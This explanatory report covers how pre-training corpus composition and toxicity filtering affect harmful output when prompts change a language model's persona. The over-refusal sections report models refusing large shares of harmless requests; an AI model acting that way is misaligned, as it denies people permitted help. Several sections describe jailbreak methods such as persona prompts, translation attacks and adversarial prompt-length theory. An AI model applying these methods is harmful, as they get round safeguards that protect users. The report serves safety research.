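# How the breadth of pre-training text affects harmful output when a language model changes persona or register

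## How a language model learns many voices, and how harmful output is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a corpus, a collection of text that usually includes web pages, books, forum threads and computer code. Many people wrote that text, some of them abusive or hostile. Before developers release a chatbot, they train the model further to answer as a polite assistant and decline harmful requests. A prompt that sets a character or a tone can still make the model write in an abusive voice.

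One remedy is filtering, which means removing documents or parts of documents from the corpus, or excluding them from what the model learns to predict. Removing a voice from the corpus may make it harder to elicit, but may also make the model less able to recognise that voice and so refuse it. For example, a model trained on text without insults may write fewer of them, but may also fail to detect one in a user's message.

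### Predicting the next token

Training starts with a single task, predicting the next token in a text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. With natural logarithms, −log p is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 4.6 when p = 0.01. The average therefore falls most when the model stops assigning near-zero probabilities to words that people do write.

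Good prediction depends on who is speaking, even though this rule does not refer to speakers. The next sentence of a court ruling depends on the court's standard phrases and on which party the judge has favoured so far. A villain's next line in a novel depends on what the villain wants and knows, and a forum reply depends on who is replying and how annoyed they are. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from the AI company Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*. They gave a model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference. That continuation is likely only if something in the model tracks that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know. Marks and his co-authors use such cases to argue that later training selects and refines one character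 from a large repertoire.

### Persona and register

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the set of traits, values and style that persists across one speaker's documents. Linguists define a register by situation, as the manner of speaking that belongs to a setting. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives news, reviews and song lyrics as typical registers.

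A forecaster on the radio might answer the question "Will it rain tomorrow?" with "Rain will reach the coast by noon and clear overnight." Texting a sister, the same forecaster writes, "yep, by lunch, take a coat". A neighbour who complains about everything posts on a local forum, "course it will, I just washed the car". The forecaster's two answers differ in register but have the same persona, someone who knows the forecast and passes it on. The neighbour's post is in the same casual register as the text message but has a different persona.

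In a real corpus, persona and register are correlated. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that correlate in the pre-training data, and register can be one of those traits. If hostile members wrote most of the forum banter in a corpus, a request for forum banter would be weak evidence for a hostile speaker. A prompt that changes only the register could then cause a persona shift, a move from the default speaker to another.

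### The stages of training

Pre-training, the first and longest stage, consists entirely of next-token prediction on the corpus. It supplies the model's vocabulary, facts, reasoning patterns and repertoire of speakers. The resulting base model has no fixed character and continues any document in the same manner. Developers can already get a rough assistant from it. Marks and his co-authors cite earlier work that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question and let the model continue the pattern.

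Midtraining here means a short last stretch of pre-training on selected text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for a phase after pre-training that is shorter than pre-training but longer than the training that follows. Developers use midtraining to strengthen particular abilities, including mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long inputs (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, 2025).

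Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to requests, which fits it to specific tasks, according to the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025). In preference training, the model produces its own answers, and people, or another model used in their place, judge them. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely and the rest less likely. Most refusals of harmful requests come from post-training, as does the assistant persona, which is the character the model adopts by default.

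Pre-training uses far more text than post-training. Minder and colleagues pre-trained their larger models on 500 billion tokens, about 500 million documents, and then post-trained them on 300,000 short conversations. Pre-training teaches the model to imitate the abusive speakers in the corpus, and any effect post-training has on that imitation comes from a small fraction as much text.

### What "breadth" can mean

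People may call a corpus broad because it draws on many sources, includes many kinds of speaker, or covers the unpleasant parts of the internet as well as the pleasant ones. A corpus can have one of these properties without the others. A large forum is a single source with thousands of speakers, and its share of toxic text (insulting, threatening, obscene or hateful language) depends mostly on its moderators. The published judgments of fifty courts come from fifty sources but sound much the same.

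In real corpora too, the number of sources is only loosely related to the variety of text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compares two public corpora. The Pile combines 22 sources, including books, code, legal texts and research papers. C4 comes from a single 2019 crawl of the web, but it still includes news, legal pages, Wikipedia and much else. A source's reputation doesn't reliably indicate its toxicity either. Within the Pile, the study's classifiers rated books as the most toxic domain and also found high-quality text there. A curator who added books for their prose would have both widened the range of sources and raised the toxic share.

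Myntti and colleagues worked with a web corpus in which a classifier had labelled each document by register. The English part held roughly 695 billion tokens of informational description, 545 billion of narrative, 314 billion of forum discussion, and only 32 billion of speech and 20 billion of lyrics. They trained one small model per register, and a model trained on the natural mixture of registers outperformed every one of them on average. The mixture therefore helped, but the benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, not harmful output.

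Minder and colleagues measured the harmful share of their documents with a safety classifier that graded each one from 0 to 5. Documents graded 3 or above made up 5.5 percent of the tokens. "Harmful" is a wider category than "toxic" because it can include dangerous knowledge, meaning facts and methods that could help someone cause serious harm. A courteous textbook may contain plenty of such knowledge.

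### Toxicity scores

Researchers usually count toxic text with a classifier. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has been the standard one for a decade. It scores a short text between 0 and 1, and the user picks the threshold above which text counts as toxic. Jigsaw's documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, and Longpre and colleagues tried five values across that range and just above it. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real corpus, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten readers would object.

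*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and collects its known errors. Perspective scores text without its context, so a reclaimed slur scores like an attack. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. It over-flags African-American English and misses implied hatred. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw also retrained the model without assigning version numbers. When other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49 percent, and a published ranking of 37 language models changed order.

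The most serious problem in filtering experiments is circularity. If a laboratory deletes everything Perspective flags and then grades the trained model with Perspective, any veiled hatred the tool misses stays in the corpus, the model learns it, and the tool misses it again in the model's output. The experiment then looks more successful than it was. A result is more convincing when at least one of its measures was not used to choose the training text.

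Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that older results keep a fixed reference, but from 2027 nobody will be able to score a new model's output with the service that most of the earlier findings relied on.

### Writing toxic text and recognising it

Toxicity generation is how much toxic text a model writes. Longpre and colleagues measured it by giving their models prompts likely to draw out abuse about gender, race or religion, and computing the fraction of continuations with a high Perspective score. Toxicity identification is how well a model recognises toxic text. To measure this, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested it on held-out ones. The fine-tuning was the same for every model, so differences in accuracy came from pre-training.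 A content moderator's tool needs good identification, and a chatbot arguably needs it too, to refuse hostile requests that contain no obvious keyword.

One of their test sets was ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) made because classifiers rely on keywords. It holds 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign, and 98.2 percent contain no profanity or slurs. The team collected 20 to 50 example sentences per group, taking many of the toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit, and gave samples to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which generated similar statements. For about 14,000 statements, they also used a toxicity classifier to influence each word choice, so that the classifier would rate toxic sentences as benign and benign ones as toxic.

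ToxiGen labels a machine-written statement as toxic if the examples in its prompt were toxic. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with the label in 94.5 percent of the toxic cases, so the labels are good but slightly noisy. Further training on ToxiGen improved existing classifiers by 7 to 19 percent on three sets of human-written text, which is some evidence that the machine-written hatred resembles what people write.

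### Attack success rate

Toxicity scores measure little of the harm in a polite answer to a dangerous question. To capture such answers, researchers use attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with under a given set of adversarial prompts. An adversarial prompt may put the request inside a role-play, a translation or a long argument. Researchers determine whether each response counts as compliance by using a judge, which can be a person, a list of phrases or another language model.

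An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how many attempts are allowed. Many studies count a request as a success if any one of K responses passes the judge. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that with p = 0.01, 90 attempts raise the rate from 1 percent to about 60 percent. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent Meta's Llama 2 the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes output highly random, and reached a success rate of 83 percent with no attack. A persona prompt scored on its best of 50 tries therefore has to beat plain requests repeated as many times before its success can be attributed to the persona.

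The measured rate of harmful output depends as much on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0 percent when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7 percent when a language model graded whether the answer was specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 responses, one of the target models simply translated the request back into English.

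Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how judge errors change a measured success rate. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the judge labels correctly and FPR is the share of failures it labels as successes. In their example, two systems both have α = 0.5 and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46 because the mix of the two kinds of error differs. A judge that does well on plain prose may mislabel a pirate's answer or a sonnet, and in a study of persona or register those errors will look like a difference in safety.

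The requests also need checking, because some may not be harmful. One published set of "harmful" prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Results also vary by chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that five runs of one benchmark on the same model varied enough to change how a researcher would interpret the results.

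### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate should be read alongside over-refusal, the share of harmless requests a model declines. To test for over-refusal, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe counterparts. Llama 2 with its original instructions fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions. They attributed this to oversensitivity to particular words. The model had learned the vocabulary of harm but could not reliably tell a harmful use from an innocent one.

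Refusing more does not reliably make a model safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports tests of 21 models with downloadable weights, which showed almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts (over-refusal) and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7 percent of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7 percent of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1 percent on both measures. Developers of much stronger models also report the two measures separately. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave somewhat more undesirable responses to harmful requests than Claude Mythos 5.

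Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response. The judges largely agreed on which responses were refusals but agreed much less on which were harmful, so a small change in over-refusal is more reliable than an equally small change in harmful compliance.

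## What toxic and hostile text corpora contain, and what filters remove

Most audits find that a few percent of the documents in a web corpus are toxic, though the figure depends heavily on how the auditor defines and measures toxicity. Filters reduce this share, but they remove pornography far more thoroughly than hateful text. They also delete harmless text by and about minorities.

### GPT-2's training text

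Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, made the first large-scale analysis of toxicity in the training text of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. They used Perspective to score two corpora for toxicity: OpenAI's own and OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. Each holds about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that 4.3 percent of documents in OpenAI's corpus and 2.1 percent in OpenWebText were toxic, meaning they scored 0.5 or more. OpenAI's corpus had the higher share even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and offensive Reddit communities.

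At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, or 3 percent, came from links posted in communities that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted to users who ask for access). Matching the two corpora showed that GPT-2 had trained on at least 40,000 documents shared in The_Donald, a quarantined community, and 4,000 shared in WhiteRights, a banned one. These documents are the linked pages, not the members' own posts, so they show what those communities circulated and only indirectly how their members talk.

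To test finished models, Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 OpenWebText sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens, as a prompt. GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of CTRL each wrote 25 continuations of every prompt, up to 20 tokens long. The chance of at least one toxic continuation was between 82 and 90 percent after a toxic prompt, and still between 44 and 60 percent after a prompt that scored below 0.5.

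The results for mild prompts are less alarming than they look. GPT-2's 48 percent is the share of these prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. If every prompt carried the same risk, only about 2.6 percent of single continuations would be toxic. The mild prompts were also not a random sample of harmless text. Half of the source sentences were toxic as wholes, but only 22 percent of the prompts were, so more than a third of the mild prompts must be the openings of sentences that turned toxic. A model that continued those prompts as the original text did would write something toxic.

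CTRL takes a label for the kind of text it should write. With the Wikipedia label and no other prompt, it produced much less toxic text than the other models. Given the sentence openings, it reached 44 percent on mild prompts, against 50 percent with the label for general web text, so a few words of prompt nearly cancelled the effect of the register label. The team also found 1,225 prompts that drew an extremely toxic continuation from every model. The harmless-looking ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of". A quotation mark introduces another speaker, so some of these prompts may have worked by changing the speaker, although the team did not test this.

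Gehman and colleagues then tried to detoxify GPT-2 with more pre-training on non-toxic documents, which lowered the toxicity rate on mild prompts from 48 to 23 percent. The same treatment with toxic documents raised it to 77 percent. Blocking a list of offensive words during generation had a much smaller effect, lowering the rate from 48 to 43 percent.

### Later audits

A page about suicide prevention and a page that encourages suicide share much of their vocabulary. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, therefore separated "topical" pages, which discuss a harm, from "toxic" pages, which promote it. Their toxic label covers misinformation, guides to fraud and encouragement of self-harm, as well as insulting or hateful language. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label a million pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from C4 and FineWeb, two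 filtered corpora made from it.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic, sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic, self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Topical, all kinds | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The filtered corpora contain much less sexual material than the raw archive, but a slightly larger share of pages promoting hate or violence. Even a share of 0.3 percent comes to 1.5 million documents in a corpus of 500 million, the size Minder and colleagues used.

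A 2021 audit by Luccioni and Viviano, cited in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025), found hate speech on 2 to 6 percent of Common Crawl pages, at least ten times the share in the table. Luccioni and Viviano relied on keywords, which also match news reports and slang. GPT-4o identified only 61 percent of the hateful pages in a hand-labelled test, but an undercount of that size explains very little of a tenfold gap. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what each team counted as hate.

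Both audits used samples, which can miss a rare but concentrated source of abuse. Altemir Marinas and colleagues instead built a search index over 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text. It returns every document containing a given phrase in under two seconds, but someone has to know which phrases to look for. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes that developers publish a "data safety report card" with both the spread of safety scores in a sample and the frequency of known harmful phrases per million tokens.

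Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in C4 and the Pile had better-rated prose than the least toxic ones, and were 2.5 times as long in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile. Documents with high and low quality scores barely differed in profanity, toxicity or sexual content. The Pile's books, which contain strong language and erotic scenes, partly explain these results. Research papers and code are rarely abusive but received low quality scores. The hostile voices in a model's training text therefore include well-written characters in long narratives as well as angry commenters.

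### How filters work

Developers usually filter for quality first, then remove duplicates, then filter for toxicity, according to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023).

Source exclusion requires the least computation of the filtering methods. The developer keeps a list of websites, most of them pornographic, and drops every page from them without examining the text. This doesn't remove abusive comments on sites that aren't on the list, such as a newspaper's website.

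A word blocklist removes every document that contains a listed word. C4 was filtered this way with a public list of obscene words, so a single match was enough to remove a medical page. The kind of harmful text removed depends on the list. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compared C4's list with a hate-speech vocabulary called Hatebase on the same web pages. C4's list mostly matched sexual words, while Hatebase mostly matched terms about race and women, though one of Hatebase's five most frequent matches was the phrase "married to".

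A toxicity classifier replaces the word list with a learned score. People or a large language model label a set of documents, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the labels. The developer runs this model over the corpus and drops every document that scores above a threshold. Mendu and colleagues trained a 149-million-parameter model this way on 253,000 pages labelled by GPT-4o. Classifiers disagree about as much as word lists do. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, a second classifier marked only 36 percent of the sentences that one widely used classifier marked as hate speech.

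A quality classifier selects for good writing instead. The developer trains a model to tell examples of good writing, such as Wikipedia articles, from random web pages, then drops pages that look too unlike the examples. Stranisci and Hardmeier built two such filters. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85 percent of all sentences but more than 90 percent of those that blocklists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The one modelled on OpenWebText kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69 percent of the flagged ones. Both filters raised the harmful share of the remaining text, as the link between toxicity and good prose in C4 and the Pile would suggest.

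### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a corpus of 100,000 documents contains 3,000 toxic ones, and a classifier scores each document from 0 to 1. With these invented figures, three thresholds might produce the following results.

| Remove documents scoring above | Toxic removed | Toxic missed | Harmless removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 2,400 | 600 | 2,900 |
| 0.3 | 2,850 | 150 | 11,600 |

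Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes 1,200 more toxic documents and 2,700 more harmless ones. Lowering it further to 0.3 removes only another 450 toxic documents but another 8,700 harmless ones. At 0.5, the classifier wrongly removes 3 percent of the harmless documents, but these make up more than half of everything it removes because harmless documents outnumber toxic ones by 32 to 1.

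Published accuracy figures can hide this effect. In Mendu and colleagues' hand-labelled test, 87 percent of the pages that GPT-4o labelled toxic were toxic, and it identified 79 percent of the toxic pages. For Perspective, the figures were 80 and 51 percent. As many as a third of the 491 test pages were toxic, compared with 2 to 4 percent of pages in the three corpora. Mistakes would therefore make up a larger share of removals in a real corpus, unless ordinary web pages are much easier to judge than the test pages.

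Filters can remove a large share of a corpus. When Longpre and colleagues applied Perspective to C4, a threshold of 0.9 removed 5 percent of the data, 0.5 removed 24 percent and 0.3 removed 39 percent. The 24 percent is much higher than the 2.1 percent that GPT-4o found in C4, or the 2.1 percent of OpenWebText that scored 0.5 or more. Longpre's team used a version of C4 without the blocklist, which explains some of the difference. The treatment of long documents may explain more, because an auditor who splits a page into short pieces and keeps the highest score will call many more pages toxic than one who scores the page as a whole. Toxicity percentages are comparable only if the teams used the same procedure.

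### What filters remove by mistake

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how often filters remove mentions of different groups of people. In five samples of about 103,000 English web pages, they identified people with an entry in the public database Wikidata and counted the mentions each filter removed. C4's word list removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. For people from post-colonial countries and minorities, the figures were 3.0 percent for women and 1.6 percent for men. The most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from the list removing pornography, as its makers intended. Perspective, with a high threshold of 0.8, treated the groups more equally but filtered very little, removing between 0.11 and 0.13 percent of mentions in every group.

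This method covers well-known people whom others write about. The evidence on how filters treat minority writers is older. Wang and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2021) and Welbl and colleagues (2021), who found that detoxifying training data marginalised minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. The cause is the bias in Perspective and similar tools described earlier. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) note in *Toxicity of the Commons* that excluding pornographic sites also reduces the amount of LGBTQ and African-American text.

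Such errors could make a persona shift worse. If a filter deletes friendly talk in a dialect but misses politely worded hatred of its speakers, the model learns about that group from a more hostile set of authors than it would have without the filter. The audits describe both types of error but do not test whether they affect a model this way.

Filters built for the web also misjudge older registers. Arnett and colleagues studied Common Corpus, a public-domain collection of mostly 18th- and 19th-century books and periodicals. A classifier trained on web text gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, and to words such as "fear" and "army". One insult on the standard blocklist appeared often in a set of historical newspapers, where it always referred to female dogs or other animals.

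Arnett and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.1 grade 2 million passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for prejudice about race or origin, gender, religion and disability. Violence scored highest. On the other scales, generally fewer than 5 percent of passages scored above 0. These rates are rough because the team checked Llama's grades against only 15 passages graded by people. A grade of 2 is for text that clearly states a prejudice without being especially aggressive. Tools that look for rude words are likely to miss such text, and a request for old-fashioned prose might lead a model to reproduce it. The team preferred not to delete passages because digitised historical text is scarce. They propose adding a content warning to mildly toxic passages and rewriting the most toxic ones.

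### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports, the latest from 2024, and found that descriptions of harm filtering had become vaguer over time. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention a method for filtering harmful text from the corpus. Google's Gemma report covered filtering in only a short paragraph about "heuristics and model-based classifiers".

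Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with 501 billion parameters, gives much more detail about filtering for quality than about filtering for harm. Reflection, which releases its models' weights, started with 100.8 trillion tokens of general English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 47.0 trillion, rule-based filters cut that to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. On harmful text, Reflection wrote that it had filtered out "not safe for work" content and scrubbed sensitive personal data, and that it would add filters for individual harms in future training. That passage does not include the tools or thresholds used, or the amount of text removed.

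Quality filtering removed 86 percent of Beam's general English web text after deduplication. Toxicity filtering with Perspective removed 39 percent of C4 at the strictest threshold that Longpre and colleagues tried. Quality filters therefore probably do more than toxicity filters to determine which speakers a model learns from, even though developers do not choose them with hostility in mind.

When a developer describes its filtering vaguely, outsiders also can't tell what else was removed. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that the same filtering methods are used for political censorship. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* article that described Chinese AI companies filtering out "problematic" information and compiling keywords that violate "core socialist values".

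### The limits of audits

An audit of a corpus shows what a model could learn from it, but how often the model writes toxic text also depends on the prompt and on post-training. Mendu and colleagues gave six base models 10,376 openings taken from web pages. GPT-4o then judged each opening together with its continuation, and labeled 9.6 percent toxic when the opening was safe and 76 percent when it was toxic. The 76 percent is probably too high, because a toxic opening could have been enough for the label regardless of the continuation. The 9.6 percent does not have that flaw, but it is not a rate for ordinary use, because the team cut the openings at the point most likely to draw out toxic text.

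The prompt can greatly change how likely a model is to produce toxic text, even when the training corpus stays the same. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text in which 4.3 percent of documents were toxic. The chance that at least one of 25 outputs was toxic was 33 percent with no prompt, 48 percent after a mild prompt and 88 percent after a toxic one.

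## Why predicting many speakers lets a prompt choose among them

A prompt can have a large effect on how toxic a model's output is. The usual explanation is that a model trained to predict many speakers acts like a weighted mixture of them, and the prompt changes the weights. This explanation also lets us roughly estimate how much more effort it takes to write a prompt that elicits toxic output after a developer filters the corpus.

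### The mixture account

In the mixture account, the probability that a model assigns to a text x is

P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … + w_N P_N(x)

N is the number of speakers. Pᵢ(x) is the probability that speaker i would produce x, and wᵢ is that speaker's weight, roughly their share of the corpus. The weights add up to 1. A "speaker" can be a person, a fictional character or a type of author, such as the regulars on a forum.

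Bayes' rule gives the weights after a prompt s:

wᵢ(s) = wᵢPᵢ(s) / P(s)

A speaker's weight increases if that speaker is more likely than the mixture as a whole to produce the prompt. The model then predicts the next words by averaging the speakers' predictions, using the new weights.

The rule is simplest with two groups, hostile speakers (h) and everyone else (o). The odds of a hostile speaker after the prompt are

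w_h(s) / w_o(s) = (w_h / w_o) × (P_h(s) / P_o(s))

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a hostile speaker is to write the prompt than a speaker who isn't hostile.

### A worked example

Suppose hostile speakers have a weight of 5 percent, close to the 5.5 percent of tokens that Minder and colleagues' classifier graded as harmful, and that they are ten times as likely as other speakers to write each hostile sentence. The odds that the speaker is hostile start at 1 to 19. Two hostile sentences multiply those odds by 100, giving 100 to 19, or a probability of 84 percent.

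Now suppose a filter removes nine-tenths of the hostile text, so that the starting weight is 0.5 percent.

| Hostile sentences in the prompt | Hostile probability, starting at 5% | Hostile probability, starting at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 34% | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | 33% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% |

A prompter can offset a tenfold cut in hostile text with about one more sentence if each sentence has a likelihood ratio of 10. More generally, if each sentence has a likelihood ratio of r, offsetting a cut in the weight of hostile text by a factor of c takes log c / log r more sentences. A tenfold cut takes 3.3 sentences to offset if r = 2, but only half a sentence if r = 100. In Mendu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o caught 79 percent of toxic pages. A filter that did as well would cut the weight almost fivefold, which would take about two-thirds of a sentence to offset if r = 10.

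Filtering helps much more when the prompt contains no hostile sentence. The hostile probability then falls from 5 to 0.5 percent. A developer could therefore see a large improvement in ordinary use but very little against a persistent attacker.

The model's own output also changes the weights, because each sentence it writes becomes part of the text it continues. In the unfiltered case, one hostile sentence from the user raises the hostile probability to 34 percent. If the model's reply is also hostile, the probability rises to 84 percent for the next sentence.

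### What the example leaves out

The example's most important omission is that a model also learns a rarely seen speaker less well. The example lowers w_h but leaves P_h and the likelihood ratio unchanged, even though the model has to learn all three from the same documents. With less hostile text to learn from, the model might treat a hostile sentence as only three times as likely to be written by a hostile speaker as by another speaker, instead of ten times. At a starting weight of 0.5 percent, two hostile sentences would then raise the probability of a hostile speaker to just 4 percent, and five would raise it above 50 percent.

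The example also treats sentences as independent evidence. In practice, a second insult usually reveals less about the writer than the first. The example also has a fixed list of speakers, whereas real models can blend traits into a speaker who appears nowhere in the corpus.

Many persona prompts, such as "Answer as a bitter old pirate", describe a speaker instead of imitating one. These prompts can still work because stories and scripts often describe a character before giving the character's lines. To cover this case, Pᵢ has to be a distribution over whole documents, including the description.

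Post-training changes the weight of each speaker again, so a hostile speaker who accounts for 5 percent of the corpus may have a far smaller weight in the finished chatbot.

### A theorem about adversarial prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that a small starting weight does not protect a model if a user can write a long enough prompt. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one behaviour, such as politeness. They then sort the speakers into an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

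P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The weight α is greater than zero.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, the average of log(P₋/P₊) for the next sentence exceeds a fixed positive number β, however much text came before.
- The ill-behaved part stays ill-behaved. After any prompt, its average score is at most γ, a negative number.

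Then for any ε > 0, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and the prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof draws the prompt from P₋. Each sentence multiplies the odds of P₋ by about e^β, so about log(1/α)/β sentences make up for its low starting weight. The other two terms bring the score close to γ. In the worked example, β is log 10, or about 2.3. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 2.9 sentences at α = 0.05 and 3.9 at α = 0.005, so a tenfold cut in α again raises the limit by one sentence.

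Common safeguards lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but do not prevent the attack. If the developer places an instruction to behave well before the user's text, the required prompt length grows in proportion to the length of that instruction. Choosing the best of n answers adds log n / β sentences to the required prompt. In a conversation, the model's polite replies raise the weight of P₊, so the attacker needs more text in total than in a single prompt.

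The theorem shows that a harmful prompt exists, but an attacker cannot draw sentences from P₋ directly. As a substitute, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model on disagreeable statements and used the copy's sentences as prompts for the original. The original's predictions moved towards the copy's, and the fitted value of log(1/α)/β was about 3 sentences. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

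They estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for Llama models. With those values, a further tenfold cut in α would lengthen the prompt an attacker needs by 0.1 to 0.5 of a sentence. The true increase is probably larger, because a copy of the model trained to be disagreeable is likely to be easier to recognise than the hostile speakers in an ordinary corpus.

The estimated β was about five times smaller for the base model than for the chat model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that preference training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

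The theorem does not apply if α is exactly zero, but filtering is unlikely to reduce it to zero because classifiers miss many toxic pages. Even a filter that removed every abusive document might leave enough quoted insults and fictional villains for a model to construct a hostile speaker.

### Evidence that models infer who is writing

The mixture account is useful only if models infer what kind of speaker produced the text they are continuing. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that they sometimes do. On this view, a model forms a partial representation of the likely author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that representation affects what it writes.

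Andreas illustrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on the articles and then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Halfway through an article, the probe identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy, which showed that the network had learned to track which type was writing. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89 percent of its output matched that type.

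Evidence from larger models comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are false. Andreas cites results from the TruthfulQA paper in which about 38 percent of answers were true with a standard prompt. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58 percent, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 percent. Neither of these two prompts contained facts about the test questions.

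Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style, which let a model group them into one persona. They tested this on Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions. They used a probe to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a question would be true, based on the model's activations before it answered. The probe's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was about 65 percent, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. The probe may have detected false assumptions in the question instead of a persona.

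They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers and tested it on factually unrelated questions from TruthfulQA. An automatic judge rated 39 percent of its answers true before this training and 74 percent after. Training on false answers instead lowered the share to 10 percent. Human graders saw the same pattern, with smaller gains. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31 percent. Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may come from a pattern in the benchmark, where "no" is often the right answer. This pattern does not as easily explain why training on false answers also made the model less truthful on the separate set.

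### An experiment with invented arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations, each labelled with an invented author, to find out how the training text matters. Every operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction.

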